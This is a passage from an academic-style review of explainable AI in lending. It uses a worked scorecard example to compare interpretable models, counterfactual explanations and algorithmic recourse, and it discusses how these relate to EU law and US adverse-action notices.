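| anyone with an income of 60, or with five years in the job and either a debt of 4 or an unpenalised postcode | 5 | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| all of those, and anyone with a debt of 4 and an unpenalised postcode | 7 | 16 of 16 (100%) |

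(The count treats "five years and a debt of 4" and "five years and an unpenalised postcode" as two conditions each.)

The two-condition rule is easy to remember and correct for 88% of applicants. Both of its mistakes concern people whose result depends on their postcode. One of them earns 45, owes 8, has five years in the job and lives in a penalised postcode. The network gives him a score of 39 and refuses him, but the rule predicts approval. He most needs to know that he would have scored 44 without the postcode penalty, which the rule omits to stay short.

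The conflict also depends on the form of the explanation. The last rule in the table needs seven conditions to match the network, but the lender's formula matches it with four weights. A reader comfortable with arithmetic might find the formula simpler, while another might prefer even the long rule. Counting doesn't show which is simpler, because the number of conditions and the number of weights are not on the same scale.

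With attributions, one can make the trade-off explicit. Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing how much each property matters and then computing the explanation with the best total. If one considers only fidelity and simplicity, and gives simplicity twice the weight of fidelity, the explanation of the lender's formula is the set of weights that minimises

sum of (explanation's weight − true weight)² + 2 × sum of the sizes of the explanation's weights

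The true weights are 1 for income, −2 for debt, 3 for years in the job and −5 for the postcode. The best explanation under this rule moves each weight one step towards zero, giving 0, −1, 2 and −4. The explanation therefore leaves out income and makes a year in the job seem to be worth two points instead of three. An applicant who is three points short and relies on the simplified weights would expect to need another year and a half in the job, when one year is enough.

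Tadesse and colleagues say that an explanation cannot be as faithful, robust, smooth and simple as possible all at once unless the model is linear. But simplicity seems to conflict with faithfulness even for a linear model, at least on their measure, because the simplest explanation sets every weight to zero, which is false of any model that uses its features.

More fidelity does not always help the reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people attributions of varying correctness and asked them to predict the model's output. They did little better than chance whether the attributions were 55% or 70% correct. The study used artificial explanations, so the exact levels may not carry over to real methods. But a lender that improved its explanations from 55% to 70% correct might report real technical progress without helping any applicant better understand why she was refused.

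The conflict between accuracy and readability sometimes comes from how engineers train a system. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, training a language model to predict loan decisions correctly made its explanations to consumers harder to read. A second round of training, on the tone of the explanations, brought the reading grade back towards the target, so accuracy and readability were compatible in this case.

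### The case for interpretable models

If simplifying a black box loses information, one could avoid the loss by not using a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for this in 2019, when she urged organisations to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. The argument has four main premises:

- When a decision has serious consequences, the people who receive or review it need a true account of how the model works.
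- A post-hoc explanation of a black box is false in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model.
- An interpretable model serves as its own explanation, so the account cannot differ from what the model does.
- For most such decisions, an interpretable model can be about as accurate as a black box.

Few people would dispute that an explanation must be true, and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* makes this a legal requirement for fully automated decisions. The claim about post-hoc explanations is right about surrogates but not about all explanations, since a counterfactual can be true of a black box, though very incomplete. A defender of interpretable models can reply that an incomplete explanation still lets the lender choose what to reveal, whereas anyone can see the postcode penalty in a published scorecard.

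The third premise is true of fidelity but not of understanding. The 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues used only logistic regressions and decision trees, which people generally regard as interpretable. Its explanations were faithful to the models, but participants still drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. The paper also cites work by Bell and colleagues, in which people found black boxes as explainable as interpretable models, possibly because the interpretable ones gave them too much information. Together with the results for the eight-feature formula, this suggests that a readable model mainly helps people with the time and skill to read it, such as auditors. Applicants will need a letter whether or not the model is readable, though a readable model would make the letter easy to check.

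The premise about accuracy is the most contested. Lundberg and Lee think complex models are often more accurate, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple, transparent models did as well. In their own experiments, a two-feature model was almost as accurate as an eight-feature one, but both models were linear, so the experiments didn't compare either one with a black box.

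These findings are compatible, because the loss of accuracy depends on the data. A loan application consists of a few dozen facts that mean something to a reader, and a weighted sum of them may capture most of the information useful for prediction. An image consists of pixels that mean nothing individually, so a short formula based on them is unlikely to work well. A lender can find out how much accuracy it would lose by training both kinds of model on data about its own past borrowers and comparing them.

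Suppose a neural network is right about 9,000 of 10,000 past borrowers and the best scorecard about 8,950. The scorecard would make 50 more mistakes, which would hurt people by refusing those who would have repaid or lending to those who could not. But this comparison is valid only if the input data are correct. If the scorecard's clear reasons led more than 50 additional applicants to notice and correct an error in their records that had caused a wrong refusal, the lender would make fewer wrong decisions with the scorecard. Nobody can know in advance whether they would, but a lender that counts only the 50 extra mistakes ignores these possible corrections.

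European law does not generally require interpretable models. Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, conclude that only a duty to provide the whole model rules out a black box. For a duty to show how the features combined in one decision, they think a method such as LIME can provide insight. The Court of Justice has since required an explanation of the principles actually applied, and LIME's linear approximation can misstate how much one more year in the job affects the result. A lender that uses a black box may therefore still comply, but it has to test its explanations against the model, which a lender that uses a scorecard can do with a calculator.

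### Understanding and unwarranted trust

Explanations that people find easy to understand may also make them overconfident. In the 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, participants understood feature importance and a picture of the model's decision boundary better than the other explanations, but were also more likely to misinterpret these two. Those who misinterpreted them were more confident than those who recognised their limits. This could be worse for a loan applicant than confusion, because a confident applicant will probably act on the misinterpretation, while a confused one may ask the lender a question.

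It is less clear that an easy explanation makes people trust the model itself. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who saw an eight-feature black box. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

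Some questionnaires treat trust in the model as a merit of the explanation. One item in the scale that Rossberg and colleagues adapted asks whether, thanks to the explanation, the person believes that the model will predict accurately for all reasonable inputs. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow in the background, a good explanation of it should make people disagree with that statement. Researchers who include the item in a total quality score would therefore give the explanation a lower score for revealing the model's flaw.

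Telling people what an explanation cannot show helped to some extent in the credit-limit study. However, participants whose chatbot only stated the limits of the SHAP chart rated the chart as less detailed than participants without a chatbot did, although both groups saw the same kind of chart. A lender that judges its letters by customer satisfaction would therefore have a reason to leave out such a warning.

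## Contrast with another outcome

An applicant may read an explanation correctly and still find that it answers a different question from hers. "Why did the lender refuse me?" has several meanings, depending on what she compares the refusal with. Philosophers call the outcome that occurred the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. A contrastive explanation accounts for the difference between them. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in philosophy and psychology, brought this idea into XAI. Miller argued that people always want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they mention only the first.

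### How the foil changes the answer

In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that just as well. Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule, an answer must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil.

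The foil can be another result, another person or another time. The lender's applicant, who scored 37, might compare her refusal with any of these approvals:

| Approval she has in mind | Score in that case | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague with the same income, debt and years in the job, in an unpenalised postcode | 45 − 12 + 9 = 42 | Her postcode |
| A neighbour with the same debt and years in the job, who earns 52 | 52 − 12 + 9 − 5 = 44 | Her income |
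| Her own approval four years ago, with the same income, debt and postcode but five years in her previous job | 45 − 12 + 15 − 5 = 43 | Her change of job |

All three answers are true of the same refusal, but each addresses only one of the three questions. The postcode can't explain why the neighbour got a loan, since the neighbour's score includes the same postcode penalty.

If the applicant doesn't say which case she has in mind, the lender has to guess. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) suggests that foils tend to resemble the fact: people are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than why it is a crow rather than an emu. The obvious guess for a refusal is "rather than approval", but this narrows the question very little, because according to Lipton, explaining why something happened rather than not happening means giving all its causes. Counterfactual methods avoid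 this problem by looking for the approved case closest to the applicant's.

Experimental evidence supports the general idea. Miller describes a study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon in which some participants described robots and others explained why the robots belonged to a category. The first group mentioned significantly more features, while the second concentrated on those that set the category apart. In user studies of software that adapts to its surroundings, Lim and Dey found that people often asked "Why not...?"

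The claim that all explanation is contrastive is more doubtful. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber think that people sometimes just want to know how something came about, usually from curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites another sceptic, Ruben, who thinks that traditional theories of explanation could accommodate contrasts anyway. The weaker claim that some explanations are contrastive is enough for credit decisions, because most people who apply for a loan hope to get it.

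More importantly, these studies are about explanation in general and don't show that counterfactuals computed from a model help anyone. State and colleagues cite a survey that found researchers had tested only 21% of counterfactual methods on people.

### Finding the nearest alternative

Wachter and colleagues turned the search for a counterfactual into a calculation. Let x be the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the desired output. The program looks for changed data x′ that minimise

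λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and the second how far the new data are from the real data. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then increases λ and repeats the search until the output is close enough to y′. Optimisation software that trains a neural network by adjusting its weights can also carry out this search, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the data instead.

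Before using the squared error, the lender should make a small correction so that only scores below the target of 40 count as errors. Without this correction, the formula treats a score of 42 as an error of two points. An unpenalised postcode alone would give the applicant 42, but the search would go on to combine the new postcode with a lower income of 43, which gives exactly 40. The explanation would then include a drop in income that the applicant neither needs nor wants.

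Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance as a first choice:

d(x, x′) = sum over features of |x − x′| ÷ MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) measures how much a feature varies. For income, it is the median of the differences between each applicant's income and the median income. A change of 3 in income then counts for less if incomes vary a lot.

This distance also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which makes the result easier to read. Squared differences spread the change over more features. With money in thousands and time in years, the smallest squared change to the applicant's income, debt and employment that reaches 40 gives an income of 45.2, a debt of 5.6 and 3.6 years in the job. If the program could also vary the postcode like any other number, its result would include a postcode that was about 62% penalised.

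Four simple counterfactuals are true of the applicant: an income of 48, a debt of 4.5, four years in the job, or an unpenalised postcode. Each is the nearest under one of the distances below. The first two columns add up the changes, in different units. The others divide the changes by the MAD, using invented figures for two lenders with the same formula but different customers. The MADs for income, debt and employment are 12, 3 and 2 at lender A, and 6, 2 and 4 at lender B.

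| Change | Money in tens of thousands, time in years | Money in thousands, time in months | MAD, lender A | MAD, lender B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +3 | 0.3 | 3 | **0.25** | 0.5 |
| Debt −1.5 | **0.15** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One more year in the job | 1 | 12 | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| Unpenalised postcode | 1 | **1** | undefined | undefined |

Scaling by the MAD removes the dependence on units but makes the answer depend on who the other customers are. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls such scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. It might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income in one lender's data and with $10,000 in a competitor's, and neither figure measures which change is easier for her.

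The postcode has no distance in the last two columns because the formula would have to divide by a median deviation of 0. The deviation is 0 because four-fifths of applicants live in unpenalised postcodes. The lender therefore has to set the postcode's weight by hand. If the weight is large enough, the postcode will never be part of the nearest counterfactual.

The choice of distance mattered just as much in an experiment by Wachter and colleagues. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, admission test score and race, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. With unweighted squared differences, the nearest counterfactual was a white student with a test score of 28.9 and a grade average of 5.3, although the scale normally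 ends around 4. With the MAD, it was a white student with the same grade average and a test score of 33.5.

The impossible grade average illustrates a general risk. Researchers use nearly the same search to find tiny changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, that make a classifier mislabel it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must describe a case that is possible as well as near.

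### Contrast, action and causes

The postcode counterfactual is as contrastive as the other three, since it shows what separated refusal from approval. But it gives the applicant no practical way to get the loan, because hardly anyone would move house for one. It may still help her challenge the refusal. Conversely, "you can ask our complaints office to review this decision" tells her what to do without contrasting the refusal with another outcome.

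A counterfactual about a model describes the model's behaviour, not what causes people to repay. Wachter and colleagues took their idea from the philosophy of knowledge, in particular from statements of the form "If q were false, S would not believe p". Such a statement describes S's beliefs, which may be mistaken. Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. If a lender's model gave points for star signs, "you would have got the loan if you were a Capricorn" could be true, although star signs have nothing to do with repayment.

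A counterfactual also does not predict what will happen when the applicant changes something in her life. If she reaches an income of 48 by moving to a new employer, her years in the job fall to zero and her score falls to 48 − 12 + 0 − 5 = 31. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines counterfactual explanations so that they also state which other features keep their values. For example, the lender could write "an income of 48, with at least three years in your current job".

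Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, which are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They add that a person checking her records for mistakes doesn't need a causal model. This seems right, because if the lender recorded her income as 45 when it was 48, correcting the figure changes nothing else. Counterfactuals are therefore more reliable for showing her which errors matter than for advising her what to do next.

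### The legal case for counterfactuals

The main legal attraction of counterfactual explanations is that a lender can tell an applicant something specific about her own refusal without having to reveal the model's formula or other people's data. An "if" sentence is also about as concise and intelligible as Article 12(1) of the GDPR could demand. Wachter and colleagues proposed that organisations give counterfactuals for all automated decisions, favourable or not, including those in which a person also took part.

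They also argued that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. The GDPR lets a person correct inaccurate data, but in their reading it does not require the organisation to say which records influenced the decision. Someone with a long file might therefore have to check tens of thousands of entries. If a counterfactual shows that a different income would have changed the decision, that person can check the income data first.

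The GDPR does not specify what happens when a loan applicant contests a decision, and how much a counterfactual helps her depends on this. If the lender corrects her data and runs the model again, the counterfactual shows which correction would reverse the result. If an employee makes a new decision without the model, the counterfactual is of little use because it only describes what the model would have done.

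Wachter and colleagues believed that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision, so a counterfactual went beyond what the law required. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a single counterfactual may not be enough to satisfy the law, although the Court looked favourably on information of this kind. Wachter and colleagues also conceded that counterfactuals may be insufficient when it is important to understand how a system works or the rationale for its decision.

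### What a counterfactual conceals

Suppose a second lender has no postcode penalty but requires a score of 45. The applicant would score 42 there and fall three points short, as she does at the first lender. Both lenders could truthfully tell her that an income of 48, a debt of 4.5 or four years in the job would have been enough. Even with all three statements, she couldn't tell which lender had penalised her for her address.

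If the penalty is unlawful, the first lender has concealed this without saying anything false. An explanation can conceal the role of race in the same way. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part. Barocas and colleagues worry that people will believe the result was under their control when it largely depended on something they could not change.

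A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the data were correct, except perhaps for the features it mentions. If the applicant has been in her job for four years but the lender recorded three, she should have scored 40 and received the loan. A letter that says "your income was 45, and 48 would have been enough" lets her check the recorded income but gives her no reason to check the record of her employment.

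The letter would be of little use to her lawyer either. To argue that the refusal was unlawful, he needs a ground or a rule to challenge. He can learn from the letter what income threshold applied to this client, but not why income counts, how much it counts, or whether the same threshold applies to other people. The lender could agree with everything in the letter and still defend the refusal. The lawyer could base an argument on the statement "Your postcode took five points off your score", or on the counterfactual about the postcode. The problem is therefore less the counterfactual form than the lender's freedom to choose which counterfactual to send.

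State and colleagues showed legal experts explanations from two contrastive methods and from SHAP. The researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts cared whether an explanation enabled people to exercise their rights.

### Assumptions shared with lists of reasons

Many of these problems also affect the lists of principal reasons that American lenders send. Barocas and colleagues call both these lists and counterfactuals "feature-highlighting explanations", because they name a few features and leave out the rest. The two can highlight different features, because the official commentary's methods compare the applicant with an average, while a counterfactual compares her with the threshold. Someone who receives only a counterfactual may get useful advice without learning what counted most against her.

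Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind both forms. One is that the data alone can put different features on a common scale, which the table of distances already gives reason to doubt. Another is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding another job, and these affect the other features differently.

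Explanations of this kind also leave out the rest of a person's life. An applicant who stays in her job to build up years there might have to turn down a position with better health insurance. If the letter mentions only income and debt, she may change jobs without knowing that this will count against her.

The last assumption is that the model stays the same, responds to each feature in one direction only, and has just two possible outcomes. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the threshold may have moved by the time she earns 48. Wachter and colleagues suggest that an organisation could commit by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms within a certain period. A complex model might also favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five, so someone who waited too long would do worse.

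Credit decisions often have more than two outcomes because lenders charge different rates. Suppose a score of 40 qualifies an applicant for an expensive loan and a score of 50 for a cheap one. The applicant would need an income of 48 for the expensive loan and 58 for the cheap one. Even paying off her whole debt would raise her score only to 49. If the letter doesn't mention the cheap loan, she may not realise that it exists. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could choose the target outcome that earns it the most.

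To pick the most useful counterfactual, a well-meaning lender would have to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, and collecting this information would invade her privacy. People tell their lawyers such things, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a duty to act in their clients' interest. Barocas and colleagues think it worth exploring whether the law should impose a similar duty on those who explain decisions. At a minimum, they want organisations to disclose how they generate explanations.

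### Giving several counterfactuals

As a remedy, computer scientists most often propose sending the applicant several different counterfactuals and letting her choose. She knows better than the lender whether she could repay 1.5 of debt or would rather wait a year. Wachter and colleagues recommended this from the start, and later methods generate such sets automatically.

Barocas and colleagues consider this one of the most promising approaches, but warn that companies will resist it because enough counterfactuals could let someone reconstruct the model. It is also unclear how many would be enough. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. In the lender's case, each of the four changes is sufficient by itself, so none is necessary,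 and there are also countless combinations.

Variety alone would not reveal the postcode, since income, debt and employment already make a varied set. A stricter rule could require the lender to say, for every feature it used, whether changing that feature alone would have reversed the decision. The imaginary lender could do this in four sentences, one of them about the postcode. The rule would work less well for a model with thousands of features. It would also not help the man with both a bankruptcy and an unpaid court judgment, since removing either alone would not have reversed his refusal.

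## Actionability for the person affected

An explanation can help a refused applicant comply, by changing her circumstances to get a better result next time, or contest the refusal, by showing that it was wrong or unlawful. Learning that one more year in her job would have been enough helps her comply, while learning that a postcode the model doesn't penalise would have been enough helps her contest, because the postcode may be a stand-in for ethnicity. Most technical work on actionability is about complying, while the European cases are mainly about contesting.

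### Complying and contesting in law

According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it. A lender that gave its reasons only after dismissing a complaint would therefore be too late.

According to State and colleagues, contesting a decision requires the organisation to have a procedure that receives challenges and answers them adequately, and the person may challenge the decision under contract, employment and discrimination law as well as the GDPR. They also cite the European data protection authorities' recommendation that organisations tell people which categories of data they used and why. The reasons could be more useful to the applicant than advice about her income. If the lender has to explain why it considers postcodes at all, she can dispute that explanation.

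American adverse-action notices help applicants both to meet a lender's criteria and to contest its decision, though they do neither very well. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) note in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* that Congress designed the notice requirement partly to teach consumers how to obtain credit, which would help them meet the criteria. The Senate committee's other aims, deterring discrimination and correcting wrong data, have more to do with contesting. The content of the notices also suits contesting better, because a lender must give its principal reasons whether or not the applicant can act on them. The lender may also write "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough, so the applicant can't use the notice to plan.

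Ustun and colleagues suggest adding to the notice a list of changes that would lead to approval. They acknowledge that such changes do not reflect the principal reasons for a decision. A lender that sent only the list would therefore probably break the American rules.

### Recourse as a calculation

Researchers use the word recourse for a change within a person's power that would turn an unfavourable output into a favourable one. Ustun and colleagues gave a formal account of it for linear models. Let x be the applicant's data, a the changes to them and f the model. A computer then looks for the changes that

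minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes that this person could make. Unlike a plain search for the nearest counterfactual, the calculation excludes impossible changes from the start. For example, nobody can become younger, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number.

The software either finds the easiest change or proves that none exists. Suppose a retired man applies to the imaginary lender. He has a pension of 44, no debts and no job, and he lives in a penalised postcode, so he scores 44 − 5 = 39. If he can't increase his pension or go back to work, he has no recourse. Many other methods could only report that they had found no change, so he would not know whether to keep looking.

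Such a proof is reliable only if the list of possible changes is realistic. If the lender assumed that anyone could double their income, nearly everyone would appear to have recourse. Ustun and colleagues therefore measure how hard the changes are as well as whether they exist. One of their cost functions measures the largest shift required in any single feature, in percentiles of the population.

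For the lender's applicant, suppose one percentile corresponds to 0.25 of income, 0.1 of debt or 0.1 of a year in the job. Reaching a score of 40 then takes a shift of 12 percentiles in income alone, 15 in debt alone or 10 in employment alone. If all three change, each has to shift by 4 percentiles, to an income of 46, a debt of 5.6 and 3.4 years in the job. Measuring a change by its largest single shift suits an audit, because it shows that nobody could get this applicant approved without moving at least one of the three by 4 percentiles. For advice to applicants, Ustun and colleagues prefer a measure that adds up the shifts and treats a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile as harder than one from the 50th to the 55th.

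Ustun and colleagues used the calculation to audit several credit models. In data on 30,000 credit-card customers, they varied a standard training setting that makes a model use fewer features. This hardly affected accuracy, but at high settings some people had no recourse, and the median change required of the others rose from 20 percentiles to 39. The obstacle was a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. The researchers point out that the lender could record only recent defaults, so that a default would eventually stop counting against a person.

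Another experiment compared a model trained on people of all ages with one trained only on people aged 35 and over, both set to approve a tenth of applicants. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. A lender that looked only at its approval rate would have missed this difference.

### Changes that cause other changes

The calculation assumes that a person can change one feature and keep the others as they are. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, show that advice based on this assumption can demand too much or fail altogether. They propose searching for the cheapest action instead, and using a causal model to work out its consequences. If a person does not act on a feature directly, its new value is

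old value + value predicted from the new causes − value predicted from the old causes

In their main example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. A search that ignores causes would find that she needs to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to her balance. Her total would then be $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so she needs a raise of only $10,000 rather than $25,000.

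Karimi and colleagues also tested the idea on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years. The causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. For 50 refused applicants, following ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than following causal advice with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on the researchers' own measure of effort and on a causal model they estimated from the same kind of data. If the causal model were wrong, the causal advice might not work.

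If the imaginary lender's applicant reaches the recommended income of 48 by changing jobs, the advice fails because her years in the job reset to zero.

| Time from now | She stays and earns 45 | She moves and earns 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 37 | 31 |
| One year | 40 | 34 |
| Two years | 43 | 37 |
| Three years | 46 | 40 |

She gets the loan two years later by following the advice than by ignoring it. A new job would have to pay 57 for her to be approved immediately. Karimi and colleagues mention this kind of action, which changes both income and length of employment, but leave it to later work because their method links each action to a single feature. The lender can avoid the mistake without a full causal model by telling her that a new job resets her length of employment.

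A change can also improve the score without improving the person's ability to repay. If the applicant borrows 1.5 from her brother to pay off part of her recorded debt, she scores 40 but owes as much as before. One list of changes that Ustun and colleagues computed for a 28-year-old includes having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none. They warn that such advice can harm people who go on to default on the loan, and suggest keeping only changes that are likely to improve repayment too. Identifying those changes again requires causal knowledge, in this case about what makes people repay.

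### Advice that expires

Even advice based on the right causes can fail if the lender retrains its model before the applicant returns. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often this happens. They trained a model, computed advice for the people it rejected, trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data, and checked whether the advice still worked.

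The share of advice that failed ranged from 0% to 100%. With bail data from 1978 and 1980, more than 96% of the advice for a logistic regression stopped working, although both versions of the model were at least 94% accurate. For a model built from boosted decision trees, less than 1% failed. After researchers corrected errors in the German credit data, between 4% and 8% of the ordinary advice for a logistic regression failed. On the same data, 96% of the causal advice failed for one type of model. A lender therefore can't predict how long its advice will last from its model's accuracy or from having taken causes into account.

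Rawal and colleagues also argue that advice that is easier to follow is more likely to stop working. The easiest change that gets the applicant approved takes her just over the threshold, so a small shift in the model can put her back below it. If the imaginary lender reduced the value of a year in the job from 3 points to 2.5, four years would give her 45 − 12 + 10 − 5 = 38, and the lender would refuse her again.

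One remedy is to compute advice that would still work after the worst change to the model that the lender thinks plausible. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, 2021) does this by alternating two steps. The program finds the small change to the model that would most weaken the current advice, then adjusts the advice to work despite that change. If the lender thought the value of a year might fall to 2.5, it would tell the applicant to wait until she had 4.8 years in the job, since 45 − 12 + 12 − 5 = 40. She would have to wait nearly twice as long, but the advice would work for any value between 2.5 and 3.

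They tested this method on 2,102 small-business loans in California from 1989 to 2012. The table shows their results for a logistic regression, where cost is the total size of the recommended changes on a common scale.

| Method | Advice that still worked after retraining | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ustun and colleagues | 16% | 1.50 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 31% | 3.57 |
| Upadhyay and colleagues | 98% | 3.14 |

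The robust advice required about twice as much effort as the least demanding method's, but less than that of Wachter and colleagues, whose method was not designed to produce lasting advice. Upadhyay and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the extra effort stays below a limit that depends on the largest model change the advice is designed to withstand. The advice is not protected against larger changes. When they computed advice for a logistic regression using data from one Portuguese school and tested it on a model trained on data from another, 67% of the robust advice still worked.

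An applicant who follows robust advice has to do more than the present model requires, because the lender is unsure how its model will change. Under the contractual promise that Wachter and colleagues suggest, the lender would take on that risk instead, and would have to approve her with four years in the job even if its new model gave her a score of 38. The promise seems fairer because the lender decides when to retrain, but it would need an end date, since a lender can't be expected to stand by a statement about a model it abandoned ten years ago.

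### What feasible advice leaves out

To give useful advice, the lender has to decide which features the applicant can change. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) lists location, gender and age group as features that people may be unable to control. If the imaginary lender follows this approach, it removes the postcode from A(x) before the search begins.

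The lender's letter will then say that an income of 48, a debt of 4.5 or four years in the job would have been enough. This is true, and the applicant can probably meet at least one of these conditions. But the letter omits the penalty, which is the ground most worth contesting. If she waits a year and gets her loan, she will have made up for a penalty she might have overturned, and the lender will continue to apply it to her neighbours.

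The retired man is worse off because there is nothing he can feasibly change, so a letter that contains only advice is useless to him. Yet he would have scored 44 in another postcode, comfortably above the threshold. People need to know more about the features they can't change when they can do less to comply.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also gives some support to including features that the person cannot change. The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed their result, and it did not limit this to data they can change. The Vienna expert's list likewise included CK's date of birth, address and sex, which she could hardly have changed to get a telephone contract.

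A person may also be able to correct a record of something she can't change. She can't change her date of birth, but she can tell the lender if it has recorded the date wrongly. If the applicant has already moved and the lender still has her old address, correcting it would raise her score to 42. A program that treats the postcode as fixed would never suggest that correction.

Information about fixed features can also save people effort. Someone who knows that her postcode counted against her can apply to a lender that doesn't use postcodes. The retired man can stop trying to improve his finances for this lender and decide whether to complain or apply elsewhere.

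The main argument against including unchangeable features in an explanation is that they make poor advice. Telling a refused loan applicant "You would have got the loan if you were ten years younger" gives her nothing to do and may well insult her. Each extra feature also makes the refusal letter longer, so she may overlook the change that would have helped. These are good reasons to leave age and postcode out of a list of recommendations, but they do not apply to a statement of why the lender refused her.

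### Separate explanations for the two purposes

The lender could therefore give the applicant a statement of reasons and, separately, advice. The two differ in more than the features they include.

| | Reasons, for contesting | Advice, for complying |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Every feature that affected the result | Only those she can change |
| When one feature changes | The others stay the same | The others may change as a consequence |
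| Model | The one that refused her | The one in use when she applies again |
| Example | "Your postcode took five points off your score. Without this, you would have scored 42 and we would have approved the loan." | "If you stay in your job for another year and nothing else changes, we will approve a new application made within three months after that." |

Using one list both to explain a refusal and to advise the applicant causes mistakes. The old model would have approved the applicant at an income of 48 with everything else unchanged, but aiming for that income turned out to be bad advice for someone who changed jobs. Robust advice such as "You need 4.8 years in your job" may be sensible, but it is false as an account of the refusal, because four years would have been enough.

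Retraining the model can make the advice useless without affecting the applicant's case against the old decision. But to decide that case, someone has to be able to run the old model on her data, so the lender needs to keep a copy of that model or a sufficient record of what the model did.

A drawback of separate explanations is that an applicant who sees an easy route to approval may ignore the reasons. This may be sensible for her, since waiting a year is less of a burden than hiring a lawyer, but if every applicant does the same, nobody challenges the penalty. The lender would have an interest in encouraging this, for example by putting the advice on the first page and the reasons in an annex. Putting both in the same letter, with the reasons first, would make this harder.

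### Who has to change

A more basic objection to recourse is that it puts the burden of change on the person. The lender chose the features, weights and threshold, but the applicant has to earn more, owe less or wait. If the model penalizes her unjustly, good advice on how to get approved only helps her adapt to the penalty.

The burden can also be unequal. Two applicants might each earn 40, owe 6 and have three years in their jobs, but live in different postcodes. The applicant in an unpenalised postcode scores 37 and needs an income of 43, while the one in a penalised postcode scores 32 and needs 48. Each could receive a true and feasible recommendation without knowing that one of them had to earn an extra 8 and the other an extra 3. Ustun and colleagues found that removing a feature from the model does not necessarily prevent such differences. In their German credit data, the difficulty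 of recourse could differ between men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk, although the model did not use gender.

The objection is strongest when recourse is treated as a substitute for contesting a decision. Ustun and colleagues also treat recourse as a requirement for the model, and suggest that regulators could demand an audit of how many people have it and how difficult the necessary changes are. A linear model gives everyone recourse if people can change all its features and it does not refuse everybody. The burden of meeting this standard would fall on the lender, which might have to stop using postcodes or count only recent defaults instead of any past default.

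That standard has a drawback because, as Ustun and colleagues note, unchangeable features can improve predictions and make a model harder to game. It also doesn't ensure that the remaining features are fair. A lender could meet it while penalising people for something they could change only with great difficulty, such as working part-time to look after a disabled child. An audit of recourse would show that the change is difficult, but somebody would still have to decide whether the lender may demand it.

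## Stability across similar people and groups

A refused applicant may compare her letter with that of a neighbour whose data are almost the same as hers. If the two letters give different reasons, she will suspect that one of them is wrong. Whether she is right depends on three properties:

- Repeatability: the same input receives the same explanation every time the method runs.
- Stability: similar inputs receive similar explanations.
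- Homogeneity: explanations are equally good, and above all equally faithful, for different groups of people.

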